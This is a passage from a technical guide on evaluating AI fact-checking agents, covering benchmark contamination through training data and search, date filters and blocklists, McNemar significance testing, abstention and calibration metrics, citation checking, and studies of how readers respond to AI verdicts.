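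Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the drop to memorised outcomes. But the placeholders also remove information that any checker would need. One claim was that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, and nobody can judge that claim about an unnamed rapper in an unnamed country. As a control, the researchers used GPT-2-XL, whose training text dates from before 2018, and it didn't get worse at recognising true claims. However, GPT-2-XL is a weak control because it was less accurate than a program that always answers "false". The test shows that the model relied on remembered facts, but not whether those facts came from a fact-check or just the news.

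Testing on claims made after the model's training ended avoids this problem, but only until newer models train on later text, as happened with LIAR-New.

### Date limits and blocked sites

| Control | What it keeps out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Claims newer than the model | Answers learned in training | Fact-checks that the search finds |
| Date limit on searches | Most pages published after the claim | Older pages that someone has since updated |
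| Blocklist of fact-checking sites | The original fact-checks | Copies and summaries on other sites |
| Archive saved before the claim | Later pages and updates | Answers learned in training |

Date limits on ordinary search engines work badly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these limits in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. They collected roughly 100 pages per question and used a model to check them for information from after the cut-off. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. An agent that opens only five pages would encounter fewer leaks, but about a third of all pages contained some later information.

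One search with a cut-off in November 2021 returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Another result was a 2016 article with a sidebar link to news of a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page wouldn't catch either. El Lahib and colleagues therefore recommend searching saved copies of the web.

A strict date limit can also make a test too hard. Lu and Setiawan tested Qwen3-14B on 2,513 AVeriTeC claims, once with all the evidence and once with only the pages they could date to before the claim. Accuracy was 84.4% in the first case and 78.2% in the second. But for 54% of the claims they couldn't date any page that early, so the model had nothing to read in the second case. On the other claims the difference was only 3.1 points, and some of that may come from losing undated pages rather than from removing hindsight.

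Blocklists fail because news of a fact-check spreads to other sites. In MultiFC, blocking fact-checking sites would have left leaks for at least 2,268 claims. One leak was a Pinterest page that called a story about the singer Merle Haggard's will fake news. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) searched the web for questions from five public test sets. The results included a page that matched both the question and its answer for 1.5% to 9.2% of questions, depending on the set. These pages came from sources including Wikipedia, academic papers, forums and sites that host datasets, and blocking all of them would remove a lot of good evidence.

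However, Dammu counts some ordinary evidence as contamination, such as an encyclopaedia article on the Anglo-Zanzibar War for a question about the shortest war in history. A tester should remove pages that repeat the test claim with its verdict, but keep pages that only state the facts.

Since no filter catches everything, the tester should also search the saved trajectories for leaks. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model to flag pages that revealed the answer to a test question. The agent Tongyi DeepResearch opened such a page for about a quarter of the questions in one medical exam set, and it answered nearly all of those correctly.

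It is harder to estimate how much leaks raise a score. The same researchers report inflation of up to four points, based on 149 difficult questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where the search returned no suspicious sites. But it found a leaked answer for only three questions, which could add at most two points. The rest of the gap may exist because the excluded questions were easier. Rerunning the affected claims with the leaking pages blocked would give a better estimate than excluding those claims from the score.

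### Comparing the agent with its baselines

The tester then runs the prompt-only baseline and single-pass retrieval with the same model on the same claims. The tester should decide beforehand how to score abstentions and which comparison matters most. If someone tries ten useless changes to an agent, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose the agent and single-pass retrieval check the same 100 claims, with these results:

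| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Single pass right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Single pass wrong** | 13 | 17 |

The agent was right on 76 claims and the single pass on 70, a gain of six points. The agent corrected 13 of the single pass's errors and introduced 7 new ones.

An exact McNemar test asks how easily chance could produce this result. It ignores the 80 claims on which both systems were right or both were wrong, because they don't favour either system. If the systems were equally good, each of the other 20 claims would be as likely to be a repair as a damage, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7, in either direction, is

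p = 2 × [C(20,13) + C(20,14) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 137,980 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.26

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k claims out of 20. Two equally good systems would therefore differ by this much about a quarter of the time. A split of 15 to 5 would give p ≈ 0.04, so with 20 changed verdicts the agent needs a net gain of ten.

The result doesn't rule out that the agent is better, either. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points worse to 15 points better. If the true rates were 13% for repairs and 7% for damages, the tester would need around 450 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

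The test also assumes that the claims are independent. The 100 FEVER claims in the audit by Pavlíček and colleagues fall into only 43 families of related claims, and a system that misreads one claim may well misread its variants. The researchers therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole families.

Testers should run each system several times, since 20 of 293 verdicts changed in one of that audit's repeats even though the requests were identical. Comparing a system with its own repeat shows how many repairs and damages to expect when the system hasn't changed. Three runs on 100 claims still test only 100 claims, so the tester can average each claim's results over the runs and then compare the two systems claim by claim.

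### Finding evidence, using it and refusing to answer

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test, WebDetective, that scores three abilities separately. It has 200 questions and a modified copy of Wikipedia. One question is who Kane Cornes's father is. The agent has to find Kane's brother, then the brother's stepmother, then her husband. The test hides each name until the agent has opened the previous page in the chain, so the agent can't skip to the answer.

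For each question, the researchers check whether the agent had enough evidence, either from the pages it opened or from memory. They test its memory with separate questions about the missing facts. The score for using evidence measures how well the agent answers when it has enough evidence. The refusal score is an F1 score that combines how often the agent refused to answer when it lacked evidence with how often its refusals were justified.

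| Model | Had enough evidence (%) | Using evidence (F1, %) | Refusing (F1, %) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 48.5 | 28.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 72.5 | 24.2 | 6.6 | 21.5 |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 54.5 | 19.5 | 54.0 | 13.5 |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but Grok-4 was much better at refusing to answer when it lacked evidence, so it would be the safer choice for fact verification. Qwen had enough evidence almost as often as Grok-4 but got fewer than half as many answers right, so better search would have helped it little.

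These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test's standard of sufficient evidence is also debatable. Brothers can have different fathers, so a careful agent could follow the whole chain and still decline to name Kane's father. WebDetective would count that as a failure to use evidence.

Testers can measure the same abilities on claims by giving the judge the reference evidence in one run and withholding it in another. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* replaced the evidence for 300 claims with text written for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter judge still gave definite verdicts on 43 of the claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the reference label. A 27-billion-parameter judge gave 21 definite verdicts, of which 17 matched. An accuracy score would count the matching verdicts as correct.

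### Accepting only some verdicts

If the agent gives a confidence level with each verdict, a user can accept only the high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of claims with an accepted verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of accepted verdicts that are right.

High selective accuracy can hide low coverage. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested models without search on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. The accuracy figure must exclude those claims, since it could otherwise be at most 57%. GPT-4o therefore gave a correct verdict on about 42% of all the claims. GPT-3.5 was less accurate, at 69.4%, but abstained less and gave a correct verdict on about 58%.

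Suppose an agent gives 100 verdicts at three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Accepting every verdict gives 76% accuracy. Accepting only verdicts with at least 80% confidence gives 80% coverage and 82.5% selective accuracy. Accepting only the most confident group gives 40% coverage and 95% selective accuracy.

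Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. It sorts verdicts into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of the verdicts:

0.4 × |0.95 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.80 − 0.70| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.06

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. If an agent that is right 76% of the time stated 76% confidence in every verdict, its calibration error would be zero, but the confidence wouldn't help the user tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

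The Brier score detects this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The agent in the table scores 0.159, while one that always stated 76% would score 0.182.

The confidence a user should require depends on the cost of errors. If publishing a wrong verdict costs $20 and a human check costs $2, accepting a verdict is cheaper than checking it only when the chance of error is below 10%. Only the 95% group in the example meets that standard. Because that group's 38 correct verdicts out of 40 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 83% to 99%, the user should confirm the threshold on new claims. A threshold chosen for the prompt-only baseline may not suit the agent, since Tian and colleagues found that search improved calibration.

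*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, July 2026) tested an agent that could answer "uncertain". The agent could use web search, two academic search tools and a tool for running code, for up to eight rounds. The test had 95 claims from eight fields, 57 true and 38 false, and every set-up used GPT-5.4. The counts of right and wrong verdicts below follow from the published percentages.

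| Set-up | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | Selective accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 92 | 3 | 0 | 96.8 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| No search, written reasoning | 92 | 3 | 0 | 96.8 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| Web search, must answer | 93 | 2 | 0 | 97.9 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Agent that can abstain | 87 | 2 | 6 | 97.8 | 0.051 | 0.039 |

The agent in the last row abstained six times but still made two errors, as many as the search set-up that answered everything. Its abstentions therefore brought no improvement over that set-up, although Yang presents the result as a useful trade of coverage for reliability. Five of the six abstentions came when the agent was relying on ordinary web pages, but this is weak evidence of caution because it relied on such pages for most of the claims.

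The claims were also too easy to show much about abstaining, because each set-up made only two or three errors. The agent's high calibration error comes partly from the scoring, which counts "uncertain" as a wrong answer but keeps the confidence attached to it. A better test would use claims that the model often gets wrong and compare the abstaining agent with a search set-up that drops its six least confident verdicts.

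### Checking the cited pages

A correct verdict may cite a page that doesn't support it. To check a citation, a reviewer should:

1. Open the address and confirm that the page exists.
2. Find the passage and check that it concerns the same person, place and date as the claim.
3. Decide whether the cited passages together settle the whole claim.
4. Check whether the page reports the fact first-hand or repeats another source, such as an existing fact-check.

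Citation accuracy varies widely between systems and tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks of research reports. On DRBench (2025), the cited page supported the statement for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. On DRACO (2026), the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower figure doesn't mean that citations got worse. The paper also notes that such benchmarks don't check whether the cited URLs exist.

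A verdict that needs several citations is more likely to include an unsound one. The claim about the Rodney King riots, for example, needs two. If each citation were independently sound 78% of the time, both would be sound 61% of the time. At 94% each, that rises to 88%.

An agent may have found a fact in its search results without citing the source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that pages returned by the search supported many uncited statements. In ChatGPT's answers, statements backed by their own citations scored 3.47 for factuality, and those backed only by uncited results scored 3.33. Statements with no support in any of these pages were less factual. Reviewers should therefore save the full search results as well as the pages the agent cited.

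### What readers do with a verdict

An accurate verdict can still fail to help the reader. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Different groups saw the headlines alone, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, with the option to see those fact-checks, or with fact-checks by people. Half the groups said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

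ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave no definite verdict on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling 3 true and 4 false and giving no definite verdict on 13.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when participants had to see them, a difference within the margin of error. The two sets of fact-checks also differed in content, so these results don't show that readers distrust machines. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT had confirmed only three of those.

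The effect depended on the verdict. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When it gave an unsure verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share it by 9.8. Both increases were measured on only two headlines, so their size may not carry over to others.

The wording may have contributed. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with "It is possible that" before saying that it had no information, and a reader could take that as mild support for the claim. A system could instead state what it searched for and what was missing, for example that it found no transcript containing the quote. The experiment didn't test such wording, so developers should try it on readers first. Until they have, sending uncertain claims to a person is safer than publishing them with an "unsure" label.

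Explanations carry a similar risk. Si, Goyal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared model explanations with a search engine in experiments with 80 crowdworkers. The explanations helped people check claims, except when the explanations were convincing but wrong. If an agent will advise readers, its test should therefore include some of its wrong verdicts, with their explanations, and measure how often readers reject them.
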